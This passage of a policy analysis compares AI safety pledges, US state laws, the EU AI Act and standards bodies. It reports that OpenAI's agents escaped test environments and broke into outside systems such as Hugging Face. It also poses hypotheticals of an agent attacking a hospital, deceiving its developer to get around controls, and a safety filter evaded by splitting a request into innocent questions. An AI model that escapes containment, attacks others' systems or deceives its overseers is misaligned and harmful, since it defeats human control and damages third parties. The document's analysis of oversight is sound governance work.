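Sources disagree on whether companies signed the Dumfries principles. Some news reports call the companies behind them signatories, including LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, which cites the BBC. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) mentions only participants, and Faisal writes that the document has no list of signatories. OpenAI's George Osborne welcomed the principles, which is weaker than agreeing to follow them. A company accused of ignoring the principles could therefore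 say that its staff had only taken part in a discussion.

### Which developers are covered

The next table adds the Seoul commitments of 2024 and covers fifteen prominent developers.

| Developer | Seoul | White House | Paris | Dumfries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Took part |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Took part |
| Google | Signed | Signed | – | Took part |
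| Nvidia | Signed later | Signed | – | Took part |
| Microsoft | Signed | – | Signed | Took part |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | – | – |
| xAI | Signed | Signed | – | – |
| Mistral AI | Signed | – | Signed | – |
| Cohere | Signed | – | Signed | – |
| Amazon | Signed | – | – | Took part |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Signed | – | – | – |
| MiniMax | Signed later | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | – |
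| Moonshot | – | – | – | – |

Twelve of the fifteen developers in the table signed at Seoul, but no autumn pledge has more than six of them. The three that didn't sign at Seoul backed none of the autumn pledges either. The newcomers in Paris were mostly smaller or more specialised companies, such as Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, and Synthesia, which makes AI video. The table's last column may be incomplete, since the Ditchley Foundation mentions "other major technology companies" without naming them.

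Nationality doesn't explain which American companies signed the European declaration in Paris. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed it even though the US government did not. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX did not sign. Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral signed, as did their governments.

### Auditing controls and evaluating models

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside scrutiny in both Washington and Paris, but the pledges cover different things. Under the White House accord, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" (quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). In Paris, developers agreed to support independent evaluation of the models themselves.

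Suppose a developer's filter is meant to block requests for help with biological weapons, and it catches nearly every request of the kind it was built to recognise. An auditor could truthfully report that the filter works as intended. An evaluator who tried to misuse the model might still get past the filter every time by splitting a request into ten innocent-looking questions, which it wasn't designed to catch. Conversely, a model may do well in an evaluator's tests while the staff who should respond to its alarms have ignored them for a month, which only an auditor would notice. A careful company would want both checks, but each pledge calls clearly for only one.

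The two sets of results also go to different readers. The White House auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, while the Paris signatories agreed to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones.

The Paris declaration's general promises are stricter than those addressed to developers. All signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. In their own paragraph, developers promise to support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that gives evaluators three days with a finished model could argue that three days is its existing practice. Strict compliance with national standards also requires little of a company in a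 country whose authorities have set few standards.

The Dumfries principles require no audit or evaluation, and no body checks whether companies follow them, according to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). Thesis9 expects them to be useful mainly for campaigners and journalists to quote back at a company. That seems right for the principle about human decisions, which is specific enough for them to identify a violation, but a breach of "prudence at the frontier is common sense" seems very hard to prove.

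### The first deadlines

The White House accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. On 3 December they agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five steps. By 31 December 2026 each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of independent directors to review compliance.

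The timetable leaves the first review with little to examine. An auditor hired on 31 December may have no standards to audit against until the end of January, when the directors are also due to meet. The auditor could check that the company had hired people and written a plan, but probably not whether the controls worked. The companies haven't set a date for finishing an audit or fully implementing the controls.

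Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so six auditors could do honest work for six signatories of the same accord and still produce reports that nobody can compare. Faisal (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to cover. The task force will now deal with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, which might help them settle on common definitions.

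Reports differ on how firm the dates are. LaCasse calls them binding but writes that any repercussions for missing them are unknown. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord nonbinding, and the White House described the steps as ones the companies "will aim" to complete. Nonbinding is the better description. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball noticed that when Trump listed the agencies that could catch people misusing AI models, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that break promises to consumers.

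Even so, the dates make this the easiest of the three pledges to check. On 1 January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. The Seoul deadline made it similarly easy to see which companies had published a framework. The Paris and Dumfries texts contain no comparable deadline.

### A common format for results

The most useful promise signatories made in Paris may be to publish their non-sensitive findings "in a standardized format". They also agreed to develop common technical standards and testing methods, and to create a public repository that could hold test protocols, benchmarks and results.

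At present, one developer might report that its model answered 70% of a set of virology questions correctly, and another that 30 of 100 novices completed a laboratory task with its model's help. A reader can't tell from these results which model is more dangerous. If both developers had to use the same test and baseline, and report the hours spent and whether testers had a version without safeguards, a reader could at least compare the results. Getting developers to report this way is mostly a matter of coordination, so the lack of a penalty matters less than it does for a promise to delay a model.

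The exception for sensitive findings could remove much of the benefit. Developers have good reasons not to publish exactly how a model helped someone grow a pathogen, but outsiders most need to compare results about biological weapons and cyberattacks. A workable format would have to report the conclusion without revealing the dangerous details, for instance by publishing the success rate and keeping the task secret, but the declaration does not specify one.

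Signatories also hope that a network of government testing bodies, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, will help make results comparable across regions. The network began in 2024 with ten members, including the United States but not China. American officials could therefore help write the methods without their government signing the declaration.

The G7's Hiroshima code already has a common questionnaire, run by the OECD. When it opened in February 2025, thirteen companies had pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven were Japanese and six were American. Twenty organisations completed the first round, and more than 50 had pledged to use the revised version by its launch in May 2026. Participation has grown, and Mistral AI's pledge added a leading European developer. But many participants don't build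 frontier models, and the figure for the revised version is for pledges, not completed reports.

The OECD's experience suggests that a shared reporting form can spread internationally even when there is no penalty for not using it. But the form achieves little alone, because companies describe their own practices in prose and nobody checks what they write. If the Paris signatories want comparable test results, they will need to agree on which tests to run, as well as the headings to report them under.

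### Where Chinese developers stand

Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, have signed the Seoul commitments, which mainly require developers to publish a safety framework. None of the three was among the companies with a published framework in METR's December 2025 comparison.

More Chinese companies have made promises at home. In December 2024 seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body set up in 2017 with support from several ministries. They promised to create safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on the risks of advanced AI. Most of these promises would be familiar to an American developer. The largest difference from the Seoul text is that the Chinese companies did not promise to publish risk thresholds,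 or to stop if they couldn't keep risks below them.

Alibaba and DeepSeek have accepted some of the same practices as their American competitors without joining any of the same agreements. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, is not on the Seoul list or any of the autumn lists.

A company that hasn't signed a pledge may still take precautions. China regulates public chatbots by law, so a Chinese developer may test its models thoroughly for reasons unrelated to any pledge. Some Chinese researchers also support risk thresholds. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" for unacceptable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings. But the framework doesn't commit DeepSeek or Alibaba to anything.

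It is unclear whether Chinese companies chose to stay out of the autumn pledges. An accord signed in the White House was unlikely to include them. The Paris declaration is open to new endorsements, but companies may hesitate to sign before their government does. The Chinese government has been promoting an alternative, a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, which it proposed in July 2025.

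The absence of Chinese companies weakens some promises more than others. Alibaba could easily adopt the Paris format for test results next year, and outsiders could then compare its results with Mistral's even if Alibaba had signed no pledge. A promise to hold back a dangerous model depends much more on what competitors do, and the American developers that favour a joint pause want Chinese companies to stop too. No current pledge commits both American and Chinese companies to hold back such a model.

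### Fragments, or steps towards one text

The three autumn pledges may be fragmented, so that a company under pressure to show that it cares about safety can pick whichever text suits it and get about the same public credit. Meta's behaviour fits this view best. Its chief executive reportedly opposed the planned industry authority, then drafted the White House accord, and Meta did not sign in Paris. Amazon signed only the Dumfries principles, the least demanding of the three.

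Microsoft fits less well with the idea that companies choose the easiest commitment. It turned down the White House accord but signed in Paris, where developers agreed to disclose risks and let outsiders evaluate their models. Paris was not obviously the easier option. The two companies that backed every commitment can't have been choosing between forums either, although signing several vague texts may be little more demanding than signing one.

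Governments have also signed some international statements and not others. In November 2023 the United States, China and the United Kingdom signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. At the Paris summit of February 2025, China signed the main statement while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. In November 2026 the United Kingdom signed in Paris and the other two did not. If these were steps towards one agreement, one would expect participation to grow with each meeting.

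The case for voluntary steps rests mainly on what companies have agreed to do. Two groups of companies and governments, meeting six weeks apart, have settled on much the same outline. In the Paris declaration, developers accept continuous monitoring, internal red-teaming, independent evaluation and independent oversight of how they are run, which roughly match the four layers of the White House accord. The 2023 White House commitments included outside red-teaming but not an audit or a committee of directors.

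The Paris signatories also presented their declaration as a continuation of earlier work, crediting the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 21 countries and the European Union made in September 2026. They don't mention the White House accord, although two of its six corporate signatories also signed in Paris. The White House accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

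Neither the four White House layers nor the Paris declaration includes the Seoul promise to set thresholds and to stop if necessary. The closest is a promise in Paris to have mechanisms for shutting a model down, which requires developers to be able to stop but sets no conditions under which they must. Steps towards a single text should keep the important parts of earlier ones, but companies have added audits and committees and left out the promise that could have been most burdensome.

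People who want stronger oversight show the same mixture of agreement and disorder. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters on AI governance published between July and October 2026 by employees of AI companies, outside evaluators, think-tank researchers and a mostly non-Western group of academics and campaigners. All four supported independent oversight, and three stressed the need for shared standards. But the organisers worked separately and relatively few people signed more than one letter, which Pielemeier takes as a sign of poor coordination. Companies and governments could likewise agree on much and still fail to produce a common text, simply because each group prefers to host its own meeting.

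### Britain's plan for Manchester

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes that leaders will approve a global agreement on AI at the Manchester summit that November, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office calls the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact and says it should cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Thesis9 relays a report that Burnham thinks waiting until the summit would be too slow.

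The G20 has a large advantage over the Paris group because its members include both the United States and China, home to most of the companies in the table above. But the G20 works by consensus, so either government could block any wording it disliked, and the easiest text to agree on might resemble the Dumfries principles. A statement by G20 leaders also can't bind companies, so each government would have to collect promises from its own developers or pass a law.

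### What would decide between the two readings

Anthropic and OpenAI will provide the earliest evidence, because they have signed both the White House and Paris texts. Each needs an auditor by the end of December and has agreed to publish evaluations in a standard format. The two pledges will have begun to work as a single pledge if the companies have the same outside body examine their controls and their models, and publish the results in a format that Microsoft and Mistral also use. The planned industry authority could help by certifying auditors for both purposes. The pledges will remain separate, even for the companies that signed both, if the White House auditors report privately to six boards using six sets of standards while the Paris signatories design a format that none of those reports follow.

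The Paris declaration is still open, and later signatures would also be evidence of whether pledges reach across borders. Google could easily sign, since it has signed or taken part in everything else. A signature from Meta or SpaceX would be stronger evidence, because each has so far backed only the American text. For Chinese developers, the better test is whether any of them publishes results in the common format, which a company might do without its government joining a Western declaration.

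Comparing the Manchester Compact's draft line by line with the promises made at Seoul, at the White House and in Paris could help show whether voluntary pledges lead to globally recognised safety practices. If the Compact kept the Seoul thresholds, the White House dates and the Paris format, and both the American and Chinese governments accepted it, the earlier pledges would look like steps towards such practices. If it attracted more governments than any earlier pledge only by leaving out the thresholds, dates and format, its long list of signatories would be evidence against that view.

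## Whether laws and formal standards produce more uniform practice

Critics of voluntary commitments want governments to make them binding. A law can force companies to keep their promises, but their practices may still differ. Suppose a law requires every developer to publish its own testing policy and follow it. One company promises twelve weeks of tests before each release, and another promises one week. If the first company stops after ten weeks, it breaks the law, while the second can comply by testing for one. Their practices differ as much as before, and the more careful company has a reason to promise less next time.

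A law could instead require twelve weeks of every company. A formal standard could achieve the same uniformity without penalties if companies chose to adopt it. The laws passed in California and New York mostly require developers to publish their own frameworks and follow them. The European Union also lets developers write their own frameworks, but has given a regulator more power to decide whether those frameworks are good enough.

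### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The law requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators, the security of model weights and the risks of using its models inside the company (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). It also protects employees who report serious dangers.

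New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of this text. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments also cut the maximum fines by nine tenths, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

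New York's law is still stricter in places. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and charge its costs to the developers.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The think tank CSIS notes that these duties are broadly worded and that legislators left the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code send their safety frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office.

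| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties apply to | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and others the Commission designates | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
| Central risk term | Systemic risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Outside evaluation | The Code requires it, with exceptions | Companies disclose how far they used it | Same as California |
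| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general, with the new office policing required filings |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
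| Start date | August 2025 for duties, August 2026 for fines | January 2026 | January 2027 |

When the European Code opened for signature in the summer of 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed all of it. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The first list of signatories included no large Chinese developer. A company that refuses the Code must still obey the Act, but has to show the Commission its compliance in some other way.

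The two American states define catastrophic risk identically. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The EU's definition of "systemic risk" sets no minimum number of victims and covers significant effects on the European market that can spread widely, including harm to health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

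### When companies write the rules they must follow

California's SB 53 fixes some weaknesses of the pledges. The pledges set no deadline for reporting on a new model, so Google could release Gemini 2.5 Pro before its model card. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a model big enough to be covered, so a similar delay for such a model would now break the law. Brookings observes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do, which makes competition fairer but creates few new duties.

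California's legislators wrote in the law's opening findings that they wanted "mandatory, standardized, and objective" reporting, but they mainly standardised a list of headings. A framework must describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta could all comply despite their different biological-weapons thresholds. OpenAI and xAI share a sentence about risk tiers that uses the EU's term "systemic risk", although xAI has no tiers. The laws have probably led these two companies to use the same terms, but not yet to follow the same practices.

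Under SB 53, a company can also change its promises without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, and xAI removed its numerical limit on dangerous answers that June. Anthropic gave other reasons, and the timing may be a coincidence. But companies' lawyers now have a good reason to prefer vague promises, because it is easier to prove in court that a precise one was broken.

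SB 53's fines are small for the large developers it covers, the smallest of which earns $1 million in less than 18 hours. If releasing a model two weeks early is worth $20 million to a company, a single $1 million fine won't deter it even if it is certain to be caught. The law doesn't specify whether skipping a month of promised tests is one violation or thirty. In Europe, a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. If the Commission imposed the maximum, the expected fine would exceed the same $20 million gain as long as the chance of being caught was above about one in thirty.

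Proof of violations may also be hard to get. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois partly addresses this problem by requiring independent audits of developers' safety practices. In July 2026 it became the only American jurisdiction to do so, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). An auditor who can see the records is more likely than a journalist to notice skipped tests.

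None of the three state laws requires a developer to hold back a dangerous model. An early version of New York's bill did, but CSIS reports that legislators removed the provision. According to CSIS, no authority could have compelled Anthropic to limit its Mythos model to vetted organisations, as it did in April 2026. By contrast, the European Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A practice of delaying dangerous releases therefore has a better legal basis in Europe than in the states where most frontier developers work.

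There is a reasonable case for laws that don't specify which safety tests companies must run. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. If California had written a particular biology test into its law in 2025, companies might still be running it long after every new model could pass. But a legislature that leaves the choice of tests to companies shouldn't expect them all to choose the same ones.

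### Enforcement so far

The first public dispute under SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by violating its own safety framework when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The dispute was mostly about the framework's wording. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyber risk, and the watchdog thought the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI thought those safeguards were required only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

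Before SB 53, no one could have ruled on such an argument. Now the attorney general could take it to court, and a ruling could settle what OpenAI's sentence means. But the ruling would apply only to that sentence, so a competitor whose framework had no such requirement would not have to change anything.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since brought a much larger case. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. At the end of September, Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI and said it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with Californian law (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses the company of misleading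 the public and knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

California's complaint against OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as "entirely foreseeable", Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, even a state government with subpoena power has had trouble finding out what happened at an AI developer.

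California's lawsuit against OpenAI could do more to make safety practices uniform than SB 53's requirement to publish a framework. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the claim that OpenAI is a public nuisance. A court that accepted this claim would judge OpenAI's monitoring against the public's right to safety rather than against a framework OpenAI wrote itself. Other developers would then know that similar monitoring was too weak, whatever their own frameworks promised. However, a ruling could take years, and the two sides may settle first.

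The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act only since August 2026, so those fines have had little time to affect their behaviour.

### Several laws at once

Countries and states can fragment safety practice by passing different laws. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and shuts down its records for a week, causing $20 million of damage but injuring nobody. Under the EU's Code, the developer would probably have to report this within days as a serious cyberattack or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The incident would fall far below California's threshold for a catastrophe, so the developer would have to report it there only if the model had also deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Regulators in the EU and California would therefore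 receive quite different sets of reports.

The laws also cover different models. As of May 2026, CSIS counted three models above California's computing threshold, all made by xAI or OpenAI, and around fifteen more between that threshold and the EU's lower one. The count relies on outside estimates and may be too low, since Anthropic has also published a document to comply with SB 53. If the count is roughly right, the American laws don't cover most of the models that the EU regulates as especially risky.

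In a post on Notice & Comment, a blog about regulation, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that a developer can't train one model for California and another for everyone else, because each training run takes months and enormous amounts of computing power. A rule in one state therefore changes the model that people get everywhere. Frazier fears that contradictory and vague state laws will slow AI development.

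If a developer can afford only one version of a model, the strictest law it faces may set its practice worldwide, which could help make practice uniform. This works as long as the laws don't contradict each other. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in immediate danger, meets both New York's and California's deadlines, so it can use one procedure for both. Laws would contradict each other if one state required a company to publish a test and another made publishing it illegal. The main duties in California and New York don't conflict, and they mostly concern what a company discloses, not how it trains its model.

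American state AI laws have become more alike. CSIS thinks California's SB 53, a modest law, had a "lock-in effect", with legislators in other states moving towards it after it passed. New York adopted California's definitions and dropped its own whistleblower protections. Both states considered requiring outside evaluation but removed the requirement before the final text. So the states have reached much of their agreement by giving up stricter rules, although Illinois kept its audits.

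Both states also let their officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, though no such rule exists yet. A developer could then follow one procedure, but New York would still require copies of the reports.

Congress could go further and replace the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Senate negotiators have discussed a stronger bill. Their September draft would also override state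 laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. In December 2025, the Trump administration also issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court.

The House draft would replace several disclosure laws with a single national one, but companies could presumably still disclose different thresholds. The Senate draft would require federal officials to decide which models were too unsafe to release, and they would find it hard to justify blocking one company's model while allowing a competitor's equally dangerous one.

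### How formal standards are made

Companies in any country can adopt a formal standard, so it can spread internationally more easily than a law. The largest publishers of AI standards are two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint committee on AI. One national body represents each country on the committee. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), the policy researcher Kristina Fort counted 39 participating countries and 26 observers.

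A member first proposes a standard. If enough countries support the proposal, their experts write a draft, and the committee collects comments and revises it. The national bodies then vote on a nearly finished version, which passes if two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. The process usually takes about three years, so a standard proposed at the time of the Seoul summit in May 2024 would appear in 2027. Fort notes that committees normally revise standards every five years, though they can start earlier. By comparison, Anthropic published five versions of its safety policy in 2026.

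ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known result so far. It describes a management system for any organisation that makes or uses AI. An organisation that follows it must adopt an AI policy, make particular people responsible for it, assess the risks and effects of its systems, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside body can then certify that the organisation meets these requirements. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

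Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 would fill some of the gaps in companies' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of twelve developers had no provision for internal audit of AI risk, and the standard requires internal audits. But it applies to a hospital that uses a chatbot as well as to OpenAI, so it leaves out most of what is particular to frontier models. It has no threshold for how much a model may help with biological weapons, no test for whether a model deceives its developer and no rule for when to stop a release. Each organisation decides how much risk it will accept, so two developers could both be certified with very different thresholds, just as both could comply with SB 53.

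Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards with more legal force. Once the Commission has formally accepted one of these standards, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025, and in October 2025 they shortened their procedures in the hope of finishing most of the work by the end of 2026. The delay was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that selects job applicants.

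The EU AI Act's harmonised standards cover high-risk uses rather than frontier models, which makes the EU's Code of Practice especially important. Independent experts wrote the Code in about ten months, with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. That is much faster than ISO develops standards, but the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

Committees can also give industry too much influence. Fort describes the major standards bodies as largely industry-led. National delegations often lack deep AI expertise and have to consult companies at home, which could let those companies write the rules through them. Cofone's warning that AI providers increasingly set the standards for their own systems applies here too. People usually have to buy ISO and IEC standards, so a campaigner in a poor country may not be able to read the standard a company says it follows.

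### Fort's case for government institutes

Fort proposes involving the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries set up from 2023 to test advanced models. They employ technical experts but don't sell AI, and they already work with one another. Fort compares three groups of countries in which institutes could write standards or advise on them.

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
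|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds and tests |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A globally inclusive body, the ISO/IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared terms and technical compatibility |

The Seoul Declaration was a statement by ten governments and the EU, separate from the companies' commitments at the same summit. Fort expects this group to move quickly because its members are few and think alike. But other countries, especially China, might reject standards they had no part in writing. Fort suggests that the group could draft standards quickly and later submit them to the larger memberships of ISO and IEC for approval.

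Talks between the United States and China would include the countries where most frontier developers work. Fort thinks they could start with rules for responding to incidents, which could also build trust. The obstacles are American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies and the exclusion of most other countries. China also has its own priorities. Fort mentions a Chinese draft standard that lists specific tests a generative model must pass before registration. It is part of a national effort that has concentrated on matters such as deepfakes and content security. Such a standard could make testing very uniform inside China but do little to align it with American tests for biological weapons.

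Working through the ISO/IEC committee would take the least political effort, because it already exists and had published 31 AI standards by August 2024. Institutes could advise their countries' delegations and supply the missing expertise, but this wouldn't make the process much faster.

Fort's ratings are informed judgements, not measurements, and some are now dated. The high rating for speed depends on the Seoul governments having similar aims. The United States has since renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it declined to sign the Paris declarations of February 2025 and November 2026. Britain has renamed its own the AI Security Institute. Both still test frontier models, but it is harder to assume their governments want the same international rules. These changes affect Fort's advice to use different groups for different standards less, because countries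 that disagree about how much risk to accept can still agree on how to record a test.

The institutes' international network has made some progress on that. At its first meeting, in November 2024, its members agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many stakeholders, repeated over time and reproducible. These aims are sensible but leave as much room for interpretation as the Seoul commitments. For example, one institute could test for three dangers and another for thirty, and both could call their assessments comprehensive.

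The network's joint tests are more concrete. In a pilot before that meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested the same Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, several languages and its tendency to make things up. In July 2025 members published a third exercise, on AI agents, covering fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. It was mainly meant to improve testing methods, not to grade the models. If institutes in different countries can get the same result from the same model, a standards committee has a reliable method to standardise. So far, though, the exercises haven't produced a test that any developer must run.

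### Measuring the effect of the laws

Any convergence in companies' safety practices since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 is as hard to attribute to the law as to voluntary commitments, because companies are still signing pledges and copying one another. To isolate the law's effect, researchers would need to find differences that only the law could explain.

SaferAI's scores are a good baseline because they cover frameworks that companies published before SB 53 took effect, and they use 65 criteria, while the law names only ten subjects. If SaferAI scored the same companies again in 2027, researchers could compare the criteria that fall under those ten subjects with the rest. If scores rose and converged only on the law's subjects, that would be good evidence that the law was responsible. If they converged equally on all criteria, imitation or pledges would be a more likely cause. Researchers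 could also check the results against developers the law doesn't cover, although there are few of them and some are subject to the EU's rules.

Researchers would also have to compare the requirements under each heading. Suppose that by 2028 every large developer has a section on biological weapons, but one requires extra safeguards when a model helps 10 more novices in 100 complete a test task, and another requires them only when it helps 40 more. The laws would have made both commitments enforceable, but practice would still be fragmented. It would have converged if the two thresholds had moved closer together without both companies simply choosing the laxer one.

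California must publish an annual summary of safety incidents from January 2027, but it has to combine and anonymise the data, so readers won't be able to compare companies. Illinois's auditors may be better able to compare them, because they will see how several developers test their models in practice. If the state asked every auditor to record the same few facts, such as the hours spent on each test and the result that would have stopped the release, it could check whether companies under the same law followed the same practices.
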